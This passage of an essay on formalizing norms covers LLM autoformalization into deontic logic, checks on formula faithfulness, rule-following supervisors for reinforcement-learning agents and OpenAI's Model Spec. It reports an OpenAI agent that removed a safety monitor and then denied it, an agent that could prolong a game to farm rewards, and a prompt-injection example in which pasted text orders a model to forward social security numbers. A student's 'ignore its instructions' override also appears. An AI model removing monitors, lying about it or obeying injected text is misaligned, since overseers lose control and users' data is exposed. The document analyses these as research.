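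GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic (SDL), proving 80 of the 103 arguments, even though SDL has the worst reputation of the logics tested. The dyadic logics caused more syntax errors, and first-order logic did best only on everyday reasoning. The system rejected contradictory premises, so the models did not succeed with SDL by proving everything from a contradiction. A more likely reason is that they resolved the conflicts in English before translating the arguments into logic.

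One argument concerns a patient with a high fever who is too confused to make decisions and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. To prove in SDL that you ought to treat the patient, GPT-4o added the premise that you ought to give the treatment when its benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against it no longer counts. This premise is very close to the conclusion. In first-order logic, GPT-4o instead added an exception to the duty to respect a refusal. The choice of logic therefore affected which moral claim the model added as well as how it wrote the claim down. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also added premises to make Gewirth's proof work, but they listed them so that readers could reject them. The success rate here counts the arguments that the model completed, which is a poor guide to how faithfully it would translate a law.

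### Checks against the source

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a system in which a model turns a rule into a formula, turns the formula back into English without seeing the original, and turns that English into a second formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model identifies the step that went wrong and the system redoes it.

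One experiment applied this method to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A separate language model compared the original rules with the versions translated back into English. Rules that failed the solver's test had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, so the test gives some indication of whether a translation preserved a rule's meaning.

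The round trip misses the error in the bonfire rule. P(b/s) becomes "After sunset, members may light a bonfire", which becomes P(b/s) again. The formulas are identical, so the rule passes even though the ban on daytime fires is missing. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two formulas can match and still have the wrong meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns against relying on the round trip, and instead compares the original text with the back-translation, clause by clause in both directions. That comparison should reveal the missing "only".

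Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured how well several checks tell correct formulas from ones with a single deliberate mistake, such as a reversed implication. They used short sentences from an existing test called ProofWriter and longer ones they had written themselves. The figures are percentages:

| Check | Short: correct accepted | Short: faulty rejected | Long: correct accepted | Long: faulty rejected |
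|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges the formula | 80.1 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 49.9 |
| Round trip with a solver | 90.3 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 98.8 |
| Clause-by-clause comparison | 53.0 | 86.3 | 59.1 | 68.4 |
| Comparison with a grammar | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On short sentences, the round trip let most faulty formulas through, because a wrong formula can come back unchanged just as a right one can. On long sentences it rejected almost everything, presumably because the models could not reproduce such formulas intact. All the models in this test were small, so current ones would probably do better, but a stronger model would not fix the first problem, because it would be even better at returning a wrong formula unchanged.

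The last row shows Clark and Katz's own method. A hand-built grammar of English lists the possible structures of a sentence, a fixed program turns each into a formula, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The method scored perfectly on short sentences partly because the test used only sentences it had already handled. It gave no verdict on about 22% of the correct ProofWriter translations.

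This method also accepts any reading that the grammar allows. For the archive that admits "students or teachers with a card", it should accept both a formula in which students need a card and one in which they don't. It accepted "No A is P" as a translation of some sentences of the form "Some A is not P", a reading that few speakers would intend. It works on single sentences in a logic without duties or permissions, so it would need to be extended a good deal to handle legal codes.

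Any test of equivalence also needs the formulas to share a vocabulary. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". One translator may write a predicate for "x passed y" and another a predicate for "x passed some exam". Both are correct, but a solver will not find them equivalent, and only the first can express which exam a student passed. Amrollahi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the model a fixed list of predicates. But choosing those predicates is already part of interpreting the text, and the round trip does not test that choice.

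Checking verdicts on sample cases avoids the problem of vocabulary, but a verdict can be right by luck, as with the bonfire in the evening. The remaining option is human review. The data protection study used one model to draft each example and four others to score it on the scenario, the format, the logic and the law. An example passed if its average score was above 70 out of 100. Using an average is risky because an example that scores zero on the law and 95 on everything else still passes, with just over 71.

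Six annotators chose 120 clear-looking examples from the roughly 400 that passed and sorted them into good and bad cases, which a legal expert then reviewed. They still found formalizations that ran without error but misstated the law. One made checking a person's identity a condition of having a right to their data, when it is only a step in exercising that right. The study cannot give an overall error rate because the annotators chose the clearer examples. It also does not show how often reviewers would disagree, because each example went to only one annotator.

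Nguyen and colleagues found that the system did well when a right depended on a short list of conditions, such as the right to take one's data to a competing service. It did badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that people break by doing nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that lawyers' time is better spent reviewing assumptions than reading every formula. A solver can find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a verdict, and a lawyer decides whether to accept them. In the confidentiality agreement, the lawyer would only have to say whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. This question is useful only if the rest of the translation is right.

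### Testing models on classical texts

All these studies used modern material, and the earlier tests of models on Islamic inheritance required answers rather than formulas. Models may well make the same kinds of mistake with a Vedic command or a Talmudic ruling, but the error rates from these studies are a poor guide to how often they would.

The models in the telecommunications study labelled every duty and permission correctly, but this result may not carry over to classical texts, because the telecommunications code signals most duties with words such as "must". A useful test would include many commands whose grammar is misleading, such as the sentence about the five five-nailed animals, which Mīmāṃsā authors read as a prohibition.

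A test of a language model's translations would have to accept more than one answer. Prabhākara's and Kumārila's readings of the command to perform the Śyena need different operators, so a tester with a single reference formula would mark one of them wrong. A fairer test would name the author and ask for that author's reading. The tester should have at least two specialists translate each passage separately, to find out how far experts agree before judging the model. The passages should come from texts that nobody has formalized, because a model may have seen published formulas during training.

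The language of the source matters too, because an English translator of the Qur'an has already chosen a meaning for disputed words such as *khamr*. A tester could give the model the Arabic and the English separately and compare the formulas. The tester should also record every background fact the model adds and whether the output identifies it as an addition.

The tax study had no equivalent of Abdelwahab's table for tayammum, the dry ablution in ritual law, which gives the ruling in all 32 possible cases. A tester could show a model the legal text without the table, then check the model's formulas against every row. The overall score could still mislead. If sickness is the only excuse, Abdelwahab's handwritten rule, which requires both sickness and a lack of water, gives the right answer in 30 of the 32 cases, or 94%, but misses two of the three cases in which tayammum is permitted. A tester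 would therefore need to score permissions and refusals separately.

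## Running formal norms inside an artificial agent

A correct formula has no effect on a machine until engineers connect it to what the machine can detect and do. In the formulas for the Śyena sacrifice, h stands for "you harm someone", but nothing in the logic determines whether h is true. An artificial agent needs sensors or other inputs to supply such facts, and it needs a list of the actions it can take. It also needs a way to derive a current duty from a conditional one, and a rule for choosing when every available action violates a norm.

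### What followed the 2018 announcement

In January 2018, the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien), where Ciabattoni works, announced that its research on the Vedas could help put ethics into machines. The announcement, *Indian Sacred Texts and the Logic of Computer Ethics*, gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash and has to decide whom to harm. A rule against harming anyone would not help, so the car would have to combine several rules, as Mīmāṃsā authors did. The researchers had also proved that Prabhākara's reading of the Śyena commands is consistent. The announcement overstated this as a proof that he was right, but Kumārila's and Maṇḍana's readings are consistent too.

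WWTF, a Viennese science fund, reports giving €628,200 to the project *Reasoning Tools for Deontic logic and Applications to Indian Sacred Texts* for 2017 to 2022. It classed only 5% of the work as artificial intelligence, with 55% as mathematical logic and 40% as Indology.

None of the agents the group has described since then runs a Vedic command. In the conference talk *Normative Reasoning*, Ciabattoni (2024) still called the ideas for applying the Mīmāṃsā findings to autonomous agents "preliminary". Abdelwahab's prototypes for the Islamic law of purification apply classical rules, but they answer questions rather than control a machine.

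The group's next project, TAIGER, combines deontic logic with machine learning. In Kurier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Ciabattoni says that ethicists, lawyers, philosophers and practitioners should decide which norms the agents follow. The 2018 announcement likewise promised tools for reasoning about duties, and did not propose programming cars with Vedic morals. But Mīmāṃsā principles have had little influence on those tools either, and the clearest example is a single restriction in a logic from October 2026.

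### From "open the curtains" to an action

A different group has worked out the whole path from an English sentence to a robot's action. SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules) come from a method that Townsend and colleagues published in 2022. Philosophers, lawyers and other experts write rules in English for a particular robot, then revise them if they conflict with one another or with what the robot can do. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the results into classical logic. Their main example, for a nursing home, comes to this:

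If a user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them unless the user is undressed. In that case, it should keep them closed and tell the user why. If the undressed user is highly distressed, however, it should open them.

The translators made several decisions by hand before they had a formula. The first was that "tells" means "asks" when the user is the subject and "says" when the robot is.

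Troquard and colleagues also translate "A unless B" as ¬B → A. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" may suggest that she stays away if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add without contradiction that she might join remotely, so this suggestion is not part of the meaning. If the sentence continues with "in which case C", the translation also includes B → C.

Next they listed the facts and duties. The robot's sensors supply the facts: a for "the user asks", d for "the user is dressed" and h for "the user is highly distressed". The duties are o, to open the curtains, n, not to open them, and s, to say why. The rule then becomes three conditionals:

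1. (a ∧ d) → o
2. (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h) → (n ∧ s)
3. (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h) → o

When a dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, the sensors make a and d true, a solver derives o from line 1, and a planning program works out how to move the curtains. Detachment is easy here because each duty is an ordinary letter that follows from an ordinary "if". But the formula sets no deadline, so a robot that opened the curtains next week would satisfy it.

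The translators also chose where to put the brackets. They treated distress as an exception to the exception for undressed users, but it could instead be an exception to the whole rule before it. Both readings give the same results here, but they would differ if the last clause also required the robot to call a nurse. If a user was dressed but highly distressed, the robot would then call a nurse under the second reading and only open the curtains under the first.

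Conflicts between rules are harder to handle in this form. Suppose another rule requires closed curtains during a heatwave, and a dressed user asks for them to be open. The solver derives both o and n but reports no conflict, because it processes them as unrelated letters. An engineer could add ¬(o ∧ n) to rule out having both duties. In this case, the rules would then contradict the facts, and every duty would follow, as in standard deontic logic (SDL).

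### What the sensors settle

Troquard and colleagues also wrote the curtain rule as logic programs, which treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it. If the camera fails, the program has no record that the user is dressed, so it treats the user as undressed. If a calm, fully dressed user then asked for the curtains to be opened, the agent would tell her that they must stay closed because she is undressed.

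This mistake is at least cautious. If the programmer had used a predicate for "undressed" instead of "dressed", the same camera failure would make the robot open the curtains on someone who might be naked. The two predicates are interchangeable in English and in classical logic, so a reviewer comparing the formula with the sentence would have no reason to object to either. In the classical logic version, by contrast, if d is unknown and the user is calm, neither o nor n follows, so the robot has no instruction.

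Even with a working camera, somebody has to decide whether a person in a dressing gown counts as dressed, and then train or program the system accordingly. Lawyers call this step qualification, which means establishing the facts of a case in the law's terms. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT*, distinguish it from interpreting the norm, and regard both as subjective and open to dispute in court. Their language, eFLINT, automates the assessment once people have settled both. Developers have used it in 11 software systems, including one in regular operation, so executable norms are practical when the facts are available in a usable form.

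### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In 2021, the Vienna group published an early design for an agent that obeys formal norms, with part of the money coming from the Vedas project. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a logical reasoner to a program that had already learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man. The program had learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn the most reward. Before each move, the combined system goes through these steps:

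1. The agent reports the positions of the characters and its possible moves, which are north, south, east, west and stop.
2. The supervisor translates this report and the norms into defeasible deontic logic.
3. A theorem prover derives which moves the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them from the list.
4. The agent makes whichever remaining move it expects to earn the most points.

Pac-Man normally avoids ghosts, but after eating a "power pellet" it can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers gave it a "vegan" norm, F(eat ghost). None of Pac-Man's five moves is called "eat", so they had to write rules specifying when a move counts as eating. For instance, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and is within one cell of the square to the north. The ghost may move away, so this rule sometimes forbids a harmless move. An engineer can write such rules exactly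 for a game, because the program records every position, but nobody could write a comparable list for "harm".

If the norms forbid every move, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and allows the moves with the highest score. When Pac-Man is trapped between two edible ghosts, it eats the one with the higher expected reward. Every norm counts equally in this score, so a rule against killing would have no more weight than a rule against littering.

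The researchers ran 100 games for each set of norms. These are the results for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts, avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

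The ban on eating ghosts lowered the average score by about 292 points. Without the ban, the agent earned about 340 points a game from ghosts, so the ban does not seem to have made the agent worse at the rest of the game.

The last row of the table shows the results after the researchers addressed a flaw they had found in the supervisor's log. Pac-Man could reach a power pellet and a blue ghost in the same move. The ghost was not edible before the move, so the rule about eating did not apply. The researchers added a norm against entering four places where violations could become unavoidable. Violations fell from one in 100 games to none, which is too small a change to show that the new norm worked. The log was still valuable because it let the researchers find a gap in the norms and fill it without retraining the agent.

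The supervisor's logic takes little from Mīmāṃsā. It defines "forbidden" as "obligatory not to" and "permitted" as "not forbidden", and Mīmāṃsā authors rejected both definitions. The definitions are adequate for a rule about ghosts, but a supervisor that uses them could not represent Kumārila's view that a guest may eat at the sacrificer's house but does better to decline.

### Penalties during training

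A filter that checks one move at a time can act too late, since an earlier move may already have made a violation unavoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld therefore had the supervisor give the agent feedback while it was learning. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced the theorem prover with numerical penalties. Each norm becomes a formula describing how an agent can violate it, and the agent loses points whenever that formula comes true. Rewarding compliance works less well because an agent also complies with a norm when the norm does not apply, so it can learn to prolong the game to collect more rewards.

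*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) applied the penalties to agents that use neural networks. One experiment gave Pac-Man three norms: it must not eat ghosts, it must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and it must give up a turn if it eats one. The first two conflict, and the third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the duty to apologize for a broken promise.

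With one learning algorithm, the agent ate about 1.1 ghosts a game, compared with 3.6 without norms. It missed the deadline in about 3% of games and almost always gave up its turn. This is close to the best it could do, since it broke the ban only about once a game, as the deadline required. A second algorithm, given only the two conflicting norms, did much worse, missing the deadline in 41% of games and winning only 18%. The same norms can therefore produce quite different behaviour, depending on how the agent learns.

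Penalties also make violations rare but do not prevent them entirely. When the only norm was the ban on eating ghosts, the first algorithm still violated it about once in 200 games.

The size of each penalty determines which norm prevails in a conflict. One option is a strict order, in which no gain on a lower norm can make up for any loss on a higher one. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car would never leave the garage. The researchers instead tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and chose the best with a formula that lets a large gain on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. This would let the car drive, but the designer has to decide how much collision risk a trip is worth.

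The penalties depend on labels that record what is true at each moment, for example that Pac-Man has just eaten a blue ghost. If the labels were wrong, an agent would be penalised for harmless acts and not for some real violations. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that correct labels would be a strong assumption in many real problems. They also tested agents that saw only images of the game, but the labels still came from outside the agent. Those agents broke the ban on eating one colour of ghost more often than agents given exact positions, because edible ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart.

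### Duties that depend on belief

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, October 2026) returns to explicit reasoning. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) The paper starts from Minimal Deontic Logic, a weak system by the philosopher Brian Chellas that allows conflicting duties. This system is closely related to basic Mīmāṃsā deontic logic (bMDL). Without its necessity operator, bMDL is the dyadic form of a system slightly stronger than Minimal Deontic Logic. The main difference is that bMDL excludes opposite duties under the same condition.

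Engesser and Ciabattoni use only a fragment of Chellas's system, in which each duty has a single proposition as its content. They say the Mīmāṃsā idea that a command has one goal inspired this restriction. The restriction blocks Ross's puzzle, because "mail the letter or burn it" can no longer be obligatory. But it also prevents a duty or ban from extending to anything else. For example, the ban on harm no longer implies a ban on the Śyena, so an engineer has to connect the two separately.

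The logic then adds conditional norms and a rule of detachment for each kind:

- (O(A/B) ∧ B) → OA
- (F(A/B) ∧ B) → FA

Van Berkel and colleagues left detachment out so that a man who desires to kill would not acquire a duty to perform the Śyena. In this logic, he would have that duty if an engineer wrote the command as an obligation. An act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, so a later step handles the conflict by weighing the violations.

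Norms can also depend on what an agent believes. An agent believes c if c is true in every situation that its information leaves open, and considers c possible if c is true in at least one. Let r be "the car moves to the right" and c be "a cyclist is to the car's right". With B for "the car believes" and M for "the car considers it possible", an engineer could write either of these norms:

- F(r/Bc). Moving right is forbidden if the car believes that a cyclist is there.
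- F(r/Mc). Moving right is forbidden if the car cannot rule out a cyclist.

An engineer can formalize the traffic rule "do not move right if a cyclist is there" in two ways. The first norm forbids the move if the car detects a cyclist, and the second forbids it unless the car has established that no cyclist is there. If the car's view is blocked, only the second norm forbids the move. The ordinary rule does not specify either version, so the engineer has to choose.

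The agent adds up the weights of the norms each action would violate and picks the action with the lowest total. Suppose an ambulance is approaching from behind and a cyclist is on the right. The duty to move right for the ambulance has weight 1, and the ban on moving right into a cyclist has weight 2, so the agent does not move right.

| | No cyclist | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Car moves right | 0 | 2 |
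| Car stays where it is | 1 | 1 |

If the car cannot tell whether a cyclist is there, it compares the worst outcome of each action. Moving could carry a penalty of 2 and staying carries a penalty of 1, so it stays. If there was no cyclist, it has delayed an ambulance unnecessarily.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the agent's choice matches the best choice given the real facts under two main conditions: the norms depend only on the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are true. They rewrite the duty so that the car must move right only if it believes that an ambulance is coming and can rule out a cyclist. The ban becomes F(r/Mc), which forbids moving right if the car considers a cyclist possible. A car that cannot rule out a cyclist therefore violates neither norm by staying put.

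The rewritten norms remove the mismatch, but the ambulance is still stuck, and the norms no longer count this as a violation. A car whose camera was too dirty to ever rule out a cyclist would never have to make way for an ambulance. Requiring true beliefs does not help, because a car that believes nothing about cyclists has no false beliefs about them. A duty to find out whether a cyclist is there would fix this, but the logic does not allow duties to have a belief, so an engineer would have to write a duty to do something specific, such as cleaning the camera.

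For norms of this kind, the search for the best action reduces to weighted MaxSAT, a standard problem with efficient solvers. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so nobody knows how well it would work with a realistic number of norms.

### The weight of the Śyena

In the Śyena case, the result depends on the weights. If an engineer wrote the command to perform the ritual as an obligation and gave it the same weight as the ban on harm, performing the ritual and sparing the enemy would tie, as they do when a machine only counts violations. To get the answer that Prabhākara, Kumārila and Maṇḍana all gave, the engineer has to give the ban more weight, and so must already know the answer.

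Maṇḍana ranked the ban higher because, he argued, no worldly gain can make up for bad karma. Taken literally, this gives the ban strict priority over any worldly gain. If that priority also applied to the mere risk of harm, the self-driving car could never drive.

Another approach is to leave such conflicts to people. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, treat norms as limits on what an agent may do and values as goals to pursue within those limits. If no acceptable action remains, they call this an unresolved conflict, which generally requires human intervention. A robot in a nursing home could call a nurse and wait, but the car in TU Wien's example would have no time to ask anyone, so its designers would have to set the weights in advance.

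## Written rules that a language model interprets directly

Before a machine can apply formal norms, engineers have to choose predicates, connect sensors and set weights. A developer can skip most of this work by leaving the norms in ordinary language and having a language model apply them. The developer writes down how the model should behave, then trains the model on the text or includes it in the model's instructions. The text can still be a specification if it is precise enough for people to tell whether the model has followed it.

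OpenAI publishes such a text, the Model Spec, for the GPT models in ChatGPT and in products that other companies build on them. The eighth version appeared on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI therefore reorganized the text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

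In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with the previous one and finds that it keeps its principles and rules of action alongside the values. He contrasts this rule-based approach with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. With a list of rules, critics can point to a specific sentence when a model misbehaves. A description of character is harder to use that way, but it may give the model more guidance where no rule applies.

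### Who can override which rule

OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each rule one of five levels of authority. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the levels in the new version. The examples here come from versions published in 2025 and 2026.

| Level | Who or what can override the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | Cooperate when authorized people shut the model down |
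| System | Only OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The company that builds the product | A maths tutor gives hints, not answers |
| User | An explicit instruction from the user | Approach questions objectively |
| Guideline | The context alone | Avoid swearing |

A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline on swearing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can also set aside objectivity by asking for a one-sided answer, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

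OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks defeasible rules, mostly by who issued them. Mīmāṃsā authors often let the more specific command prevail, but in the Spec a general instruction from a higher level overrides a specific one from a lower level. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and give only hints, and a student then tells it to ignore its instructions and solve a particular problem. The model should still give only a hint, even though the student's request is more specific.

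In the 2025 version, if two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails, but if two root principles conflict, the model should do nothing. Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

Doing nothing is a sensible default for a chatbot, but it favours prohibitions over duties. If every root rule were a prohibition, doing nothing would satisfy them all and they could never conflict, so the default matters only when a root rule requires an action. For example, a new root principle requires the model to report signs of dangerous behaviour if it has a proper channel for doing so. If the evidence included somebody's medical records and another root rule forbade exposing them, the model would stay silent under the 2025 default. A self-driving car has no such default, because a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour keeps moving if its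 software does nothing.

### What OpenAI fixes and what it leaves open

The strictest limits cover help with catastrophic harms, such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse or mass surveillance. The October version adds a root principle about human oversight. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model must accept monitoring, correction, replacement and shutdown by people with the authority to order them. It must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. OpenAI reasons that the model's judgement may be wrong even when it is confident, so it should not override legitimate decisions by the people responsible for it.

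OpenAI also moved a rule in the other direction, from a root principle to a user-level default. The rule covers controlling side effects, such as deleting files or spending money. The model still needs explicit and specific permission for actions that would place a large unexpected burden on the user or harm others beyond what social norms allow. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference.

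Most of the remaining rules are defaults. OpenAI deleted most of its style instructions, which had included being warm and using Markdown, a text format. It left these choices to users' preferences. It also deleted "love humanity" as a separate section. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company writes detailed rules. Intelligence can often replace rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it does not determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make all the decisions. Rules also make behaviour more predictable when the model knows little about a user's situation.

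OpenAI gives a different reason for keeping the firm rules few. It expects people to use AI as widely as they use the internet, so it wants to restrict everyone only where it thinks this is necessary. It also does not want the model to pursue OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, because if the model obeyed only the instructions it judged good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for its users.

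### What plain language keeps

A model that reads the original sentence can use the purpose and context that a formula leaves out. In one of the 2025 examples, a developer writes that the model is an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The developer has not forbidden talk about sport, so a literal translation would not forbid it either. The model should still steer the conversation back to cooking, because the request goes against the spirit of the instruction.

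Under the 2025 version, a model may use the purpose of an instruction to interpret it, but may not pursue goals that nobody gave it. If a user describes a quarrel with a colleague, the model can suggest ways to make peace but must not write to the colleague on its own initiative. Purpose can therefore extend a restriction, as when jurists extended the ban on wine, but cannot authorize an action the user did not ask for.

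Ordinary language also makes it easier to handle exceptions that nobody foresaw. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes an example from the new version of the Model Spec in which an agent that pays a user's bills automatically receives one with changed bank details. The agent should ask before paying, although the user never listed this as an exception. In a logic of defaults, someone would have had to list changed bank details among the facts that block payment.

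Sometimes only the user knows the missing fact. In one example from the new Spec, a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse asks it to order a chocolate lava cake. Let c stand for "the model orders the cake" and i for "the user is acting on impulse". The earlier request is roughly F(c/i), but the model does not know whether i is true. Ordering straight away ignores the earlier request, and refusing gives it too much weight. Both are violations under the Spec. The model should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would rather wait before deciding.

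A formal system could ask the same question if its designer had marked i as a fact for the user to supply. A language model has the advantage of not needing the question prepared in advance, but it may fail to recognize that it should ask, and then it will guess. The new Spec tries to limit the harm from wrong guesses by instructing the model to distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. Inferred preferences may never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above.

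### Rules for reading the rules

OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle what its drafters did not foresee. The nyāyas of Mīmāṃsā and the inference rules of the Talmud are in some ways a closer parallel, though OpenAI does not make this comparison. The Spec, Mīmāṃsā and the Talmud each have a second set of rules for interpreting the first. In the Spec, this second set includes hermeneutic rules about which words count as instructions and deontic rules about which instruction prevails.

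| Problem | Model Spec (2025) | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Which words are commands? | Text in quotation marks, web pages and files has no authority by default | Hermeneutic nyāyas settle where a command begins and ends |
| Which source prevails? | The higher level | The Veda prevails over a Smṛti text that would make it meaningless |
| What if neither of two rules has priority? | At root level, do nothing | In Mīmāṃsā, the agent chooses, as a last resort |
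| What if a rule has no stated purpose? | Infer what the people behind it wanted | Śabara appealed to the overall purpose of the Veda |
| How do decided cases help? | Examples show a compliant answer and usually a violation | Rabbis extended rulings to similar cases |

The rule about sources also resembles the Talmudic law of sacrifices, because a language model has to track where each sentence came from, just as a reasoner applying that law has to remember how each ruling was learned. Suppose a user pastes in an article about productivity that ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The instruction is worded like a genuine request, but it probably came from the article and not the user, so the model should treat it as suspect and check with the user before doing anything.

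The Spec has an advantage over Mīmāṃsā because when readers disagree about a rule, OpenAI can say what it meant and rewrite the sentence. Mīmāṃsā authors had nobody to ask, which is partly why they needed so many principles. But the model cannot consult OpenAI during a conversation, so it has to act on its own reading until the next revision.

Rabbis and Mīmāṃsā authors reached their interpretations by answering objections, whereas under the 2025 Spec a model should generally refuse to argue with users about how higher-level rules apply to its current behaviour. This makes sense because people use clever arguments to talk models out of safety rules, but it also means that a user who has correctly spotted a misreading cannot get it corrected on the spot.

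Examples raise the same problem that the rabbis had with choosing columns. In one of the Spec's examples, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. A model could learn from this that it should help with any legal business, or with any business whose customers knowingly accept the risk. Both lessons support helping the tobacco company, but they may lead to different answers for a legal business that sells devices for secretly tracking a spouse.

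OpenAI tries to choose examples near such boundaries. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new ones are not near them, because several considerations support the same answer. If he is right, those examples show which answer is correct but not which consideration should prevail when considerations conflict. Adding more interpretive rules would not entirely remove the difficulty, because those rules are also written in ordinary language. For example, a model told to follow "the spirit of an instruction" still has to decide what that phrase means.

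### "Must", "should" and the appearance of duty

The wording of a sentence can influence a model more than its content does. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested this by adding "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to existing sentences. They used 445 items from a dataset about duties and 445 from a dataset of everyday situations that they treated as containing no obligations. They then asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", given its context and meaning. The figures are the percentages to which each model answered yes:

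| Model | Duties, without the words | Duties, with the words | Everyday, without the words | Everyday, with the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 99 | 4 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 93 | 1 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 100 | 0 | 54 |
| Gemma 9B | 90 | 100 | 1 | 89 |
| Qwen 7B | 39 | 97 | 2 | 88 |

"Must" had the strongest effect on the everyday sentences, with the models judging 86% of them deontic on average, and "have to" had the weakest, at 64%. The models still showed the bias when asked whether the sentence was an obligation, or whether it required compliance in all cases.

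These percentages are not error rates, because "You should take an umbrella" does express a kind of "ought", even if it is only advice, and adding words like "should" changed people's answers too. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating of the everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. This comparison is better evidence of bias than the percentages, because it shows that the model relied on these words much more than people did.

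GPT-4o also missed duties when the sentences lacked the added words that signal them. People gave these sentences an average of 3.11, and GPT-4o gave them 0.30. This may be the more serious fault for classical texts, whose grammar can be misleading.

All these models are now old, and judging a sentence is different from acting on it. Park and colleagues also found that they could reduce the bias without retraining by giving the model labelled examples with the reasoning for each label. Still, the result suggests a test for the Model Spec, where a rule's force depends on its level of authority and not on its verb. The 2025 version uses "should" even in root rules. A tester could replace "should" with "must" in a rule, keep its level the same, and see whether the model lets users override it less often. If so, the wording is changing the rule's authority.

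### Testing instead of proof

A logician can prove that a duty follows from a set of formulas, but nobody can prove in the same way that a language model will comply with the Model Spec. The Spec does not define its terms as a logic does, and the model's behaviour comes from training, not from executing a list of rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

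In March, OpenAI gave four reasons for such gaps. Training may lag behind changes to the text. It may accidentally teach something that contradicts the text. It cannot cover every situation users will produce. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. The last problem resembles the flawed encoding of Kant, which reached the expected verdict on lying for the wrong reason. A reader could find the fault in that encoding by inspecting its printed definition, which a language model does not have.

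OpenAI uses a set of test scenarios called Model Spec Evals to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. The set covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that newer models broadly comply better than older ones. Some of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written later, though OpenAI considers this effect small. A few examples per statement can reveal that a model has misunderstood a rule, but they are weak evidence of how it handles unusual cases.

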